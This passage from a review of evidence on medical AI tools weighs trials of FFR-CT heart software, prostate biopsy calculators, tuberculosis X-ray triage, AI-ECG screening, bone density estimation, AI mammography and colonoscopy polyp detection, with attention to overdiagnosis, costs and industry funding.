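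Kharabish and ElGuindy doubt that the patients were as likely to have heart disease as the researchers supposed, since nearly three-quarters of those sent straight to catheterisation had no blockage. Almost any sensible screening test would have done well with such patients. PLATFORM also included 204 people whose doctors had planned a non-invasive test. Among them, FFR-CT did not reduce the share who had a catheterisation that found no blockage, and it exposed patients to more radiation. An editorial quoted by the cardiology site CRTonline adds that their care cost more, and argues for reserving the software for people already due to have a catheterisation.

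FORECAST was one of two randomised trials that followed. *Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography* (Curzen, Nicholas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the trial recruited 1,400 patients from British chest pain clinics, with a grant from HeartFlow. Half had a coronary CT, plus analysis with FFR-CT software if the scan showed a narrowing of 40% or more, and the others had standard care. After nine months, 136 patients in the software group had had a catheterisation, compared with 175 in the standard care group. Most of the difference came from patients whose arteries turned out to be unobstructed, who numbered 30 in the software group and 62 in the other. Average costs were £1,605 with the software and £1,491 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. NICE, which assesses treatments for the British health service, had expected large savings.

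*Comparison of an Initial Risk-Based Testing Strategy vs Usual Testing* (Douglas, Nanna and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of PRECISE, a trial sponsored by HeartFlow that randomised 2,103 people in North America and Europe. In one group, the fifth of patients at lowest risk were told to wait without a test, and the others had a CT, with FFR-CT where needed. In the other group, doctors chose a stress test or a catheter. Catheterisation found no blockage in 27 patients in the first group and 107 in the second. Because the trial changed both who was tested and which test they had, nobody can say how much of that difference came from the FFR-CT software.

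FISH&CHIPS studied the software's use in ordinary practice. From 2018 NHS England paid for the software, so hospitals could use it free of charge. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues, 2025) compared 35,688 patients who had a coronary CT at 27 English hospitals before the software arrived with 54,865 who had one afterwards. Doctors sent about 14% of the later scans for analysis. Two authors worked for HeartFlow.

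| Share of patients, with software vs without | FORECAST, 9 months | PRECISE, about 1 year | FISH&CHIPS, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a catheterisation | 19.5% vs 25.0% | 12.8% vs 16.9% | 14.9% vs 16.0% |
| Had one that found no blockage (in FISH&CHIPS, one that led to no stent or bypass) | 4.3% vs 8.9% | 2.6% vs 10.2% | 7.3% vs 8.7% |
| Had a stent, angioplasty or bypass | 14.6% vs 13.9% | 9.2% vs 5.2% | 7.6% vs 7.3% |
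| Had a heart attack | 1.3% vs 0.4% | 1.2% vs 0.5% | 1.3% vs 1.2% |

Catheterisations fell by 61% in PLATFORM, 22% in FORECAST and 7% in FISH&CHIPS, probably because the trials had different comparison groups. Everyone in PLATFORM's main group was due for a catheter, whereas everyone in FISH&CHIPS had a CT first and most never needed a catheter. The FORECAST results fit this explanation, because doctors recorded before randomisation which test they would otherwise order. The 94 patients due for a catheter made up 7% of the trial but accounted for 17 of the 39 catheterisations avoided. Among the 912 who would have had a CT anyway, the software made little difference to catheterisation, and costs were 20% higher.

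If the software caused the whole fall in catheterisations in FISH&CHIPS, doctors used about 13 analyses for each one avoided. Other heart tests that don't use a catheter also fell, from 189 to 167 per 1,000 patients. Fairbairn and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of tests rose if FFR-CT counts as one, but argue that patients don't experience it as a test because it uses a scan they have already had.

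### More stents

In PRECISE, 42 fewer people in the software group had a catheterisation, but 43 more had a stent, angioplasty or bypass. Doctors found a blockage in 80% of that group's catheterisations, compared with 40% under usual care, and they tend to treat the blockages they find. FISH&CHIPS had a small rise in stents, and FORECAST had no clear change.

It is uncertain whether the additional procedures helped. Douglas and colleagues point out that 49 patients in the software group had a procedure for the more dangerous patterns of disease, compared with 26 under usual care, so usual testing may have missed some people who needed treatment. But a year later, about 16% of patients in each group had frequent chest pain. Curzen and colleagues cite ISCHEMIA, a large trial in which adding such procedures to drug treatment relieved chest pain but did not improve survival or prevent heart attacks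 overall.

The trial's main measure of success combined deaths, heart attacks and catheterisations that found no blockage, so an unnecessary stent in a narrowed artery would not have counted against the software. Local habits probably matter too. Catheterisations and invasive treatments both fell in *Real world impact of added FFR-CT to coronary CT angiography*, a before-and-after study of routine care.

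### Heart attacks and missed disease

In all three studies, more patients had heart attacks with the software than without it. The difference could be due to chance in each trial, but FORECAST and PRECISE together had 22 non-fatal heart attacks with the software and 8 without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 60. This is a rough sum of two trials with different comparison groups, and it does not show that the software caused the extra heart attacks. In PRECISE, four heart attacks in the software group and one in the other were complications of a procedure, which fits with the software group's larger number of stents.

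In FISH&CHIPS, the adjusted risk of a heart attack was 18% higher after the software was introduced. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers matched similar patients, and the later group also lived through more of the COVID-19 pandemic. Death rates were the same. Douglas and colleagues call their safety comparison inconclusive and ask for more trials. Longer follow-up could favour the software, because half of the software group in PRECISE were taking cholesterol-lowering drugs after a year, compared with 42% under usual care. In SCOT-HEART, the benefit of a coronary CT took years to become clear.

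The software might also clear people who have a dangerous blockage. Bell, Nicol and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic Value of Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography–Derived Fractional Flow Reserve*, followed the 7,836 patients in FISH&CHIPS whose scans HeartFlow had analysed. About 1.5% of those with a normal value had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within three years. That low rate is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many blockages the software missed, because only about one in nine patients with a normal value had a catheterisation within two years. Four in five of all the analysed patients also took statins, which lower the risk of these events whether or not the software is right. Two of these authors work for HeartFlow as well.

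Curzen and colleagues suggest starting drug treatment for everyone with early disease on a CT and ordering FFR-CT only if chest pain persists and doctors are considering a stent. The hospital could use the existing CT scan for FFR-CT. This would probably avoid some of the additional stents, but none of these trials tested it.

### Prostate biopsies

MRI already lets some men with a raised PSA level avoid a biopsy, and software might help more men avoid one. In *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency* (2026), Sushentsev, Arya and colleagues built a calculator that combines the radiologist's suspicion score, a risk score from Lucida Medical's software, and the PSA level divided by the size of the prostate. They trained it on 770 men and applied it to the records of 252 others at six British hospitals.

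Doctors had sent 137 of the 252 men for a biopsy and found a clinically significant cancer in 79 of them and a low-grade one in 17. Had they followed the calculator, they would have done 28 fewer biopsies, missed one significant cancer and found seven fewer low-grade cancers. With a stricter cut-off, they would have done 46 fewer biopsies and missed four significant cancers. Without AI, if they had taken biopsies only from men with a suspicion score of at least 4 out of 5 or a high PSA level for the size of their prostate, they would have done nine fewer biopsies and missed the same single cancer. The software therefore accounts for about 19 of the 28 avoided biopsies.

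The men's care had already taken place, so the study cannot show whether doctors would trust the calculator. Fifteen of the 28 men had an equivocal spot on their scan, and a urologist might want to biopsy it whatever the software advised. The researchers also assumed that the 115 men who had no biopsy were free of significant cancer, so a tumour that both the doctors and the software missed would not count as missed. They seem to have chosen the cut-offs to match detection rates in the same 252 men, which would make the results look better than they should.

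Men who skip a biopsy would still need monitoring. Sushentsev and colleagues suggest a PSA test every three months, perhaps for three years, so a man might have a dozen blood tests instead of one biopsy. They want a randomised trial before hospitals adopt the calculator. Many of the researchers work for Lucida Medical, advise it or own shares in it.

### Eye examinations for young people with diabetes

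In the ACCESS trial, published in 2024, Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomised 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at an American diabetes clinic. Half had their retinas photographed at the clinic, and software gave a result without a doctor reading the images. The others were referred to an eye specialist and told why the visit mattered. The US National Eye Institute funded the trial, and the founder of the company that makes the software was a co-author.

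Within six months, all 81 patients in the software group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of the 83 in the referral group. This was partly because patients in the software group didn't need a separate trip for the examination. The software flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them went on to see a specialist. The number who saw a specialist after a flag was therefore close to the 18 who saw one by referral, although more than four times as many patients were examined in the software group.

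Nine of the flagged patients did not see a specialist in that time, so an easier test did not solve the problem of follow-up. Serious eye damage is uncommon at this age, which suggests that many of the 25 flags were false positives. The trial gives little information about missed disease, because patients whom the software cleared did not need to see a specialist.

### Tuberculosis

Doctors can confirm tuberculosis with a molecular test on sputum, but many clinics in poor countries cannot afford one for everyone who coughs. Software can read chest X-rays first to select the people who need the sputum test. In 2020 Khan, Majidulla and colleagues tested two such programs on 2,198 people with symptoms in Karachi. Laboratory cultures confirmed tuberculosis in 272 of them. Both programs detected about 93% of the cases, and the better one correctly cleared 75% of the people without the disease.

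On those figures, a clinic using the better program would do about 735 sputum tests instead of 2,198 and miss about 19 of the 272 cases. If the clinic could have tested everyone, it would have found those 19 people without the program. The case for triage is strongest where tests are scarcest. A clinic that had only 735 tests and gave them out at random would find about 91 cases, compared with 253 if the software chose whom to test.

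Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) obtained a similar result in Dhaka, where each of five programs could halve the number of sputum tests among 23,954 people and still catch more than 90% of cases. This accuracy may not hold elsewhere, because old scars from earlier infections can look like active disease and programs score the same X-ray differently. Each clinic therefore has to choose a cut-off for its own patients. A cut-off that works among people with a cough may send too many healthy people for testing if it is used to screen whole villages.

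### Choosing whom to test

Software can also help doctors decide who needs a risky test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital between 2010 and 2015. At each visit, doctors had to decide whether to test for a newly blocked heart artery, using a stress test or a catheter. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the visits to predict whether a test would find a blockage, using only what was in the records when the doctors decided. They checked its predictions on the remaining third.

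On average, testing cost about $90,000 for each year of life saved, which is cost-effective by common American standards. But 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, and the model could have identified them in advance. Many patients with a high predicted risk were not tested.

That second finding is harder to establish, because nobody knows what a test would have shown in a patient who never had one. The doctor may have seen something reassuring that wasn't in the records. This concern was justified, because adding electrocardiogram tracings to the model lowered its predicted risk for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. The researchers therefore looked at these patients' outcomes in the 30 days after the visit. Serious heart problems occurred at a rate above the guideline threshold for testing, and a third of them were fatal.

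Their strongest evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some emergency staff order more heart tests than others, and patients don't choose who is on duty when they arrive. Similar patients who come in at the same hour on different days can therefore have different chances of being tested, for reasons unrelated to their health. If testing helps, patients who arrive on high-testing shifts should do better.

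Across all patients, those seen on high-testing shifts did no better. Among patients the model rated high-risk, however, those seen on these shifts were 35% less likely to die over the next year and 42% less likely to have a heart attack or dangerous heart rhythm. The comparison is fair only if the shifts saw similar patients. Patients' recorded characteristics were largely similar across shifts, and tests found blockages about as often on high-testing shifts as on others. If staff who test more also gave better care in other ways, low-risk patients should have benefited too.

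Fees can explain why doctors test too much, but they can't easily explain why the same doctors leave high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors misjudge risk, partly by giving too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Abaluck and colleagues' findings on lung clots agree with this. Pressing doctors to test less can do harm, because those who test least also skip more of the high-risk patients.

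The estimated number of untested patients who should have had a test equals 61% of the number tested. That is close to the share of tests that were not worth doing, so a hospital that followed the model would do about as many tests as before, but on different people. The model ran on past records, and no doctor saw its scores while treating a patient. Before using it, a hospital would have to find out whether seeing a score changes doctors' decisions.

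### Who the trials leave out

FORECAST and PRECISE, like PROMISE and SCOT-HEART, enrolled people whose doctors had already decided to investigate their chest pain. The prostate study included men who had already had an MRI, and the Karachi patients had already come forward with symptoms. Studies like these can measure how often a new test replaces another, but not how many more people get tested, since they don't include people whom doctors would test only because the new test is easy.

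In FISH&CHIPS, catheterisations fell from 160 to 149 per 1,000 people who had a coronary CT. If the number of people scanned grew by more than about 7%, and doctors catheterised the additional patients as often as everyone else, the total number of catheterisations would rise. The additional patients would probably be healthier, so the break-even point is likely to be higher, perhaps 15% if doctors catheterised them half as often. Curzen and colleagues report that coronary CT became much easier to get in Britain during those years, for reasons that had little to do with the software.

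PRECISE is unusual because it also tried to limit testing. A score based on characteristics such as age and risk factors identified 214 patients in the software group who could safely wait for a test, and 138 of them had none in the following year. None of the 214 died or had a heart attack, but with so few patients, that result is still compatible with a true risk of up to about 1.4%.

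## Trials in which AI finds more disease, and what is done about it

The trials of blood-flow software enrolled people whose doctors already suspected heart disease. Other researchers have run software on ECGs, old CTs, X-rays, mammograms or live colonoscopy video, and compared what happened to patients with and without its findings. Most of these patients had no symptoms of the disease the software looked for.

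The formula for the testing threshold implies that extra detection is worth most when treatment does a lot of good for sick people and little harm to healthy ones. A cheap drug with proven benefit fits that description well, but surgery does not. If nothing else mattered, AI would help most where a finding leads to tablets, less where it leads to another scan, and least where it leads to an operation.

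### Coronary calcium and statins

*Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) reports NOTIFY-1, a trial in which researchers ran software over chest CTs taken of 2,113 Stanford patients between 2014 and 2019. None of the patients had known artery disease or had previously been prescribed a statin. The software found coronary calcium in 424. The researchers then removed people whose records made them unsuitable, and a radiologist confirmed the calcium in 173 of the remaining 194. The researchers randomly chose 86 of the 173 and sent each patient and their family doctor a notice that included a picture of the calcium in the patient's arteries and the guidelines' advice on statins. The other 87 had usual care.

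Within six months, doctors had prescribed a statin to 44 of the 86 notified patients (51%) and 6 of the 87 others (7%). The calcium was visible on all of these scans, but radiologists often ignore it or bury it in the report, according to the cardiologist Ron Blankstein (interviewed in Hall 2026, *SCCT*). The increase in prescriptions therefore came as much from telling people about the calcium as from the software.

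Notified patients also had more tests for coronary artery disease (13 versus 2), or about one extra test for every eight people notified, compared with one extra statin prescription for every two or three. Testing someone without symptoms can lead to a stent, but a trial with 86 notified patients is too small to show how often that happens.

Blankstein's group in Boston is running a larger trial, AI INFORM, with software from Nanox, which helped pay for the trial. The first results cover 660 patients at one centre, all with calcium on an earlier chest CT. The researchers alerted the doctors of about half of them, through a message in the patient's record and an email. After a year, 63% of these patients had started or stepped up cholesterol-lowering treatment, compared with 19% of the others. LDL, the kind of cholesterol that statins lower, fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the first group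 and 4 mg/dL in the second. Blankstein takes this as a sign that patients were taking their tablets.

Unlike in NOTIFY-1, the two groups in AI INFORM had heart imaging equally often, at about 17%. This may be because AI INFORM alerted only doctors, whereas a patient who has received a picture of deposits in their own arteries may well ask for a test. Nine patients whose doctors were alerted died during the year, compared with two in the other group. A statin is very unlikely to kill anyone that quickly, and only four of the nine deaths were cardiovascular. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, but the trial provides no reassurance about survival.

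Pooled results from older statin trials showed about 22% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events for each 39 mg/dL fall in LDL. By that estimate, the 13 mg/dL difference in AI INFORM would mean about 8% fewer. If one in ten of these patients would otherwise have had such an event within ten years, notifying the doctors of 1,000 patients would prevent about eight events, provided the patients kept taking the drug.

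It is less clear that calcium is a better guide to who needs a statin than the risk scores doctors already use. In CorCal Outcomes, a trial without AI, researchers advised 5,772 Americans on statins based on either a calcium scan or a score calculated from risk factors such as blood pressure (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). After about four years, 2.7% of each group had died, had a heart attack or stroke, or had a procedure to open or bypass an artery. These events were too rare for the trial to establish that calcium was as good a guide as the score.

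The score led to a statin recommendation more than three times as often as the calcium scan did, but only 23% of the people it led to a recommendation for kept taking the drug, compared with 62% of those whose recommendation came from a calcium scan. As a result, roughly the same number of people took statins in both groups. Using calcium in place of the score would spare many people a prescription they wouldn't follow. NOTIFY-1 and AI INFORM used calcium on top of ordinary care, where it can only add people to treatment.

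Neither notification trial was large enough to show whether notified patients have fewer heart attacks. Stanford planned a trial large enough to show this, which would count deaths, heart attacks and strokes over six years among people who had a lung cancer scan. Its status is uncertain. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* lists it as about to enrol 40,000 people, but Syfrah's (2023) copy of the registry record, updated in February 2026, marks it as withdrawn. UCLA's *Health Enhanced Artery Risk Tracking With Widespread Implementation and Screening Effort* describes a still larger study of an expected 120,000 people, which had not begun recruiting. It will track prescriptions, cholesterol levels, visits and heart tests. Its comparison group gets the same notification six months later, which is too soon for any difference in heart attacks to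 appear.

Doctors are not waiting for outcome trials before acting on calcium found in ordinary chest CTs. The 2026 American cholesterol guideline already supports using it in treatment decisions, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. PSA testing also spread before its outcome trials reported. But statins were known to prevent heart attacks before anyone looked for calcium this way, whereas in 1990 nobody knew whether operating on PSA-detected cancers saved lives.

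### A weak heart, found on an ECG

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low value means a weak heart, and drugs can slow the decline if doctors know about it. Doctors measure the ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Software can estimate from an ordinary ECG who is likely to have a low value, which human readers can't do reliably.

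*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports EAGLE, a trial that randomised 120 American primary care teams. The 22,641 patients had no known heart failure and received an ECG in routine care. The software scored every ECG, but only half the teams saw the results. A positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and doctors who neither ordered one nor gave a reason got follow-up emails, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

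Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the AI electrocardiogram results and 1.6% of patients whose teams did not. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* that the software flagged 6% of patients in each group. Of the 692 flagged patients whose doctors saw the results, 343 (50%) had an echocardiogram, compared with 253 (38%) of the 664 whose doctors did not.

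If every diagnosis in EAGLE came from an echocardiogram, about 39% of the flagged patients who had the scan had a weak heart when doctors saw the flag, and about 38% did when doctors didn't see it. The software therefore led doctors to scan patients they would otherwise have missed, who were about as likely to be ill as the ones they would have picked themselves. This is unusual. When testing for lung clots spread, doctors found fewer clots per scan because they were scanning healthier people.

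Overall, 19.2% of EAGLE patients whose teams saw the results had an echocardiogram, compared with 18.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, it means two extra scans for each extra diagnosis. The alerts added well-targeted scans but didn't reduce the others. Among patients the software had cleared, 17.3% had an echocardiogram when doctors saw the result and 17.0% when they didn't. These counts don't support the suggestion by Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, that the alerts lead doctors to order fewer low-yield scans.

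A trial among hospital inpatients in Taiwan had a similar result. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of 6,840 patients when they had the software and in 1.1% of 6,791 when they did not. About 17% of patients in each group had an echocardiogram. Doctors who received alerts asked a cardiologist to see 29% of high-risk patients, compared with 24% for doctors who did not, and the cardiologists may have been better at choosing whom to scan.

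Ahmed and colleagues pooled these two trials with a third among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. They estimate 36% more diagnoses with AI, or one extra for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial provides little evidence about the software alone, because it required an echocardiogram for every woman in the AI group.

In EAGLE, 95% of the diagnosed patients received at least one heart drug. But *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show that patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital. Thao and colleagues used a model to estimate the benefit of screening. They assumed that doctors would prescribe two inexpensive drugs to everyone found to have an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and that these people would benefit as much as patients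 in the drug trials. In the model, screening gained 0.014 years of healthy life per person, or about five days, at an extra cost of $386. That comes to about $28,000 for each healthy year, which American payers would usually consider good value.

The model leaves out the milder cases. EAGLE counted any ejection fraction up to 50% as a diagnosis, but only 0.9% of patients in the AI group had one of 40% or less, compared with 0.6% of the control group. More than half of the people diagnosed had an ejection fraction above 40%, where the benefit of treatment is less certain.

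One trial did measure deaths. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, alerted Taiwanese hospital doctors when software estimated from an ECG that a patient was at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors could receive alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was barely statistically significant. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which may explain the lower death rate. The software estimated the risk of death without identifying a disease, and the patients were already in medical care, so their doctors could act at once.

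### Bone density from an ordinary X-ray

A low bone density estimate on an X-ray leads first to a DXA scan and only then to a drug. The OPSCAN trial in Taipei tested both steps. *Osteoporotic Precise Screening Using Chest Radiography and Artificial Neural Network* (2024) describes the trial's population as people aged 40 or over who had had a chest X-ray. The software read X-rays from 40,658 of them and classed 4,912 as high risk. According to AuntMinnie's *AI could improve DEXA screening for osteoporosis*, the researchers offered half of the 4,912 a free DXA scan and left the rest to usual care.

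Only 315 of the 2,456 people (13%) accepted the offer. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) reports that 237 of the 315 had osteoporosis. Including those diagnosed in other ways, 272 people in the offered group (11%) had a new diagnosis, compared with 27 (1.1%) under usual care. People in the offered group were also much more likely to start treatment.

The software was right about three in four of the people who came for the scan, though they may have had other reasons to worry about their bones. Seven in eight people stayed away, which lost most of the benefit. The radiologists Andrew Smith and Steven Rothenberg concluded in an editorial that cost was not the main barrier, since the scan was free.

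The evidence for Rho, a Canadian program that estimates bone density from X-rays of several parts of the body, is weaker. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* (Raja and Reddy, 2026) summarises a study by Jayarajah and colleagues at Sunnybrook, a Toronto hospital. The software flagged 655 of 987 patients, and the rate of new osteoporosis diagnoses was 12%, against 5% in the comparison group. The study wasn't randomised, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. DecenTrialz's *Clinical Deployment and Validation of Rho*, which seems to describe the same study, lists Rho's maker, 16 Bit, as lead sponsor and Amgen, which sells osteoporosis drugs, as a collaborator.

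Rho flags two patients in three, which isn't very selective, because of where its cut-off is set. It looks for bone density below the normal range, according to Henderson, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, and a large share of people over 50 fall into that group without having osteoporosis. The radiologist decides whether to put the score in the report, and the doctor who ordered the X-ray decides what to do about it. AuntMinnie's *AI x-ray tool improves screening for osteoporosis* reports that 19% of the Sunnybrook patients had a DXA scan within six months. At another Toronto hospital group, more than 10,000 people were X-rayed, more than 7,000 were flagged, and 314, fewer than one in 20 of those flagged, were sent for a bone scan, according to a company account in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025).

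Neither OPSCAN nor the Rho study counted fractures. A British trial without AI gives some idea of what to expect. Shepstone and colleagues (2018) randomised 12,483 women aged 70 to 85 to either usual care or a questionnaire on fracture risk, followed by a DXA scan for those at high risk. Over five years, 2.6% of the screened women broke a hip, compared with 3.5% of the others, although total fractures were not clearly lower. Hip fractures are far rarer among younger people who have chest X-rays, so there are fewer to prevent.

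### Breast screening

A suspicious mammogram leads to more images and often a biopsy, and a cancer diagnosis almost always leads to surgery. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cite estimates of overdiagnosis from about 10% to more than 50%.

False positives can also lead to surveillance that finds little cancer. When radiologists judge a finding "probably benign", they usually ask the woman to come back for another exam within months. Doctors find cancer in about 0.4% of these women over two years, which is close to the rate among women in general. In an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, 77% of women returned for their next mammogram after a clear result, but only 61% did after a false positive that led to this kind of early follow-up. The extra monitoring may therefore lead some women to miss their regular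 screening.

Adding a more sensitive test usually makes this worse. Wang and colleagues cite a Japanese trial in which adding ultrasound to mammography raised detection from three to five cancers per 1,000 women, with 37 more false-positive recalls and 27 more biopsies per 1,000. Older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms also had a poor record.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, did better. The researchers randomised about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest score and one read the rest. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on the riskiest images.

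Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists found cancer in 338 of 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 of 52,872 in the standard group (5.0 per 1,000). They recalled 1,110 women with AI and 1,027 without it. Most of the extra recalls were cancers, so false alarms were nearly equal (772 with AI and 765 without). The radiologists also did 44% less reading with AI.

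In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, in The Lancet. These are cancers found between screening rounds, and there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The trial was designed to show that AI was not worse by this measure, and it did. It didn't show that AI was better, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

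The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer found between rounds, known as interval cancers. The net difference is 65 extra cancers that would otherwise have been found later or not at all. An optimistic interpretation is that nearly all of these were dangerous cancers caught early. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ, confined to the milk ducts, and the increase included high-grade cases but none of the lowest grade. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59.

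The same results can also be read sceptically. Most of the added invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and these are the kind most likely to include harmless ones. Some in situ cancers never become invasive. Powell and colleagues' objection to prostate MRI also applies here, since no one can tell from a cancer's grade whether finding it sooner would change its course.

The hopeful reading has somewhat more support, because a test that mostly added harmless disease should have added low-grade disease, and MASAI's didn't. But a small cancer can take several years to cause symptoms, so the interval cancer rate may not show whether most of the 65 were early finds or overdiagnoses. If they were early finds, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would take many more years.

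Results from routine practice agree with MASAI on detection. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared screening with and without AI among 463,094 women in Germany, where radiologists chose whether to use the software. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the mammograms of 55,581 women were read both ways, one radiologist with AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists without it detected 250. Neither study is better than MASAI for distinguishing early detection from overdiagnosis.

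### Polyps in the bowel

During a colonoscopy, software can draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. Doctors remove most polyps on the spot, because one type, the adenoma, sometimes turns into cancer over many years. A patient with several adenomas, or a large one, has to come back sooner for another colonoscopy.

Randomised trials consistently show that doctors find more growths when they use the software. Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 trials with 36,201 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. But the number of advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer, was almost the same, at 0.16 per colonoscopy with the software and 0.15 without it. In an early Chinese trial, Pu Wang, Tyler Berzin and colleagues (2019) found that most of the extra adenomas were no more than 5 millimetres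 across, and that doctors using the software also removed about twice as many of a harmless type of polyp.

Mori and colleagues (2023) pooled nine trials with 5,796 patients and applied the guidelines to each patient's polyps to see how this affects surveillance. Under American rules, 11.3% of patients with the software needed a repeat colonoscopy after about three years, compared with 8.4% without it. Under European rules, the figures were 7.4% and 6.1%. The software put up to three more patients in every hundred under close monitoring, mostly without finding anything more dangerous.

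In a 2025 BMJ guideline, an international panel made a weak recommendation against routine use of the software, meaning that well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently. None of the trials had followed patients long enough to count cancers, so the panel relied on a model. For every 10,000 people over ten years, the model predicted about 11 fewer bowel cancers, 2 fewer deaths and 635 more colonoscopies. The American Gastroenterological Association considered much the same evidence that year and recommended neither for nor against the software.

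The extra colonoscopies would do little direct harm. At the 0.04% perforation rate that Böttcher and Felder use, 635 extra colonoscopies per 10,000 people screened would cause about one perforation for every 40,000 people screened, though removing more polyps adds some risk. The larger problem is that it would take about 58 colonoscopies to prevent one cancer. In a health service with a waiting list, some of those appointments would otherwise go to people with bleeding or a positive stool test, who are far more likely to have cancer.

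### Does the next step explain where detection helps?

| Trial | Tested | Flagged or recalled | Findings, with AI vs without | What followed | Health outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTIFY-1 | 2,113 | 424 | Calcium confirmed in 173, of whom 86 notified | Statins: 51% vs 7% | Not measured |
| EAGLE | 22,641 | 6% | Weak heart: 2.1% vs 1.6% | Drugs for 95% of those diagnosed | Modelled only |
| OPSCAN | 40,658 | 4,912 | Osteoporosis: 11% vs 1.1% of those flagged | More drug treatment | Not measured |
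| Rho (not randomised) | 987 | 655 | Osteoporosis: 12% vs 5% | DXA for 19% | Not measured |
| MASAI | 105,915 | 2.1% vs 1.9% | Cancer: 6.4 vs 5.0 per 1,000 | Mostly surgery | Interval cancers: 1.55 vs 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Nine colonoscopy trials | 5,796 | Not applicable | More small adenomas | Frequent surveillance: 11.3% vs 8.4% (American rules) | Modelled only |

Sorting the trials by the treatment a finding leads to predicts how much harm a mistake does. Someone with harmless calcium takes a tablet they don't need, whereas a woman with a harmless cancer loses part or all of a breast and may also have radiation. But the type of treatment is a poor guide to where more detection helps. Mammography has the most encouraging health results of the detection trials in the table, even though it leads to surgery. Colonoscopy software leads to quick and fairly safe removal of polyps, but its predicted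 benefit is slight.

The severity of the added disease explains more of the pattern. In EAGLE, the extra scans found a weak heart as often as the scans doctors had already wanted. MASAI found more small cancers but also more high-grade ones. The extra growths that the polyp software found were mostly tiny, and even a cheap, safe treatment does little good for a person who wasn't in danger. NOTIFY-1 falls in between because the amount of calcium varied widely and any confirmed deposit qualified for reporting.

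The sorting is also imperfect because a finding can lead to several kinds of action or to none. Some NOTIFY-1 patients had heart tests as well as a statin, and most flagged OPSCAN patients had neither a scan nor a drug. Follow-up guidelines can matter as much as the software. Mori and colleagues applied two sets of guidelines to the same polyps in the same patients, and found that AI added 2.9 patients per 100 to surveillance under the American guidelines and 1.3 under the European ones.

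## What happens when AI reads scans at scale: who is reached and who waits

Hospitals that run an AI program on every scan usually have no comparison group, unlike trials. Their records are still useful because they cover more patients than most trials can enrol and show how many flags staff had to handle under ordinary conditions.

### Half a million chest X-rays

From January 2025 to August 2026, 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania ran software from the Prague company Carebot on routine chest X-rays taken for any reason. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that radiologists reviewed the images and an external panel took a second look at those the software had marked. Patients whose X-rays still looked suspicious had further tests such as a CT, a bronchoscopy or a biopsy. Those who needed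 a CT had it within 29 days of the X-ray.

The programme covered 494,688 X-rays. Reviewers selected 4,288 for follow-up, and doctors diagnosed 209 new cancers, or one for about every 2,400 X-rays and one for every 21 selected. Screening finds far more cancers per person when participants are chosen for their high risk. In a Tuscan pilot that gave CT scans to 663 heavy smokers aged 55 to 75, doctors confirmed 16 lung cancers, or one for every 41 people.

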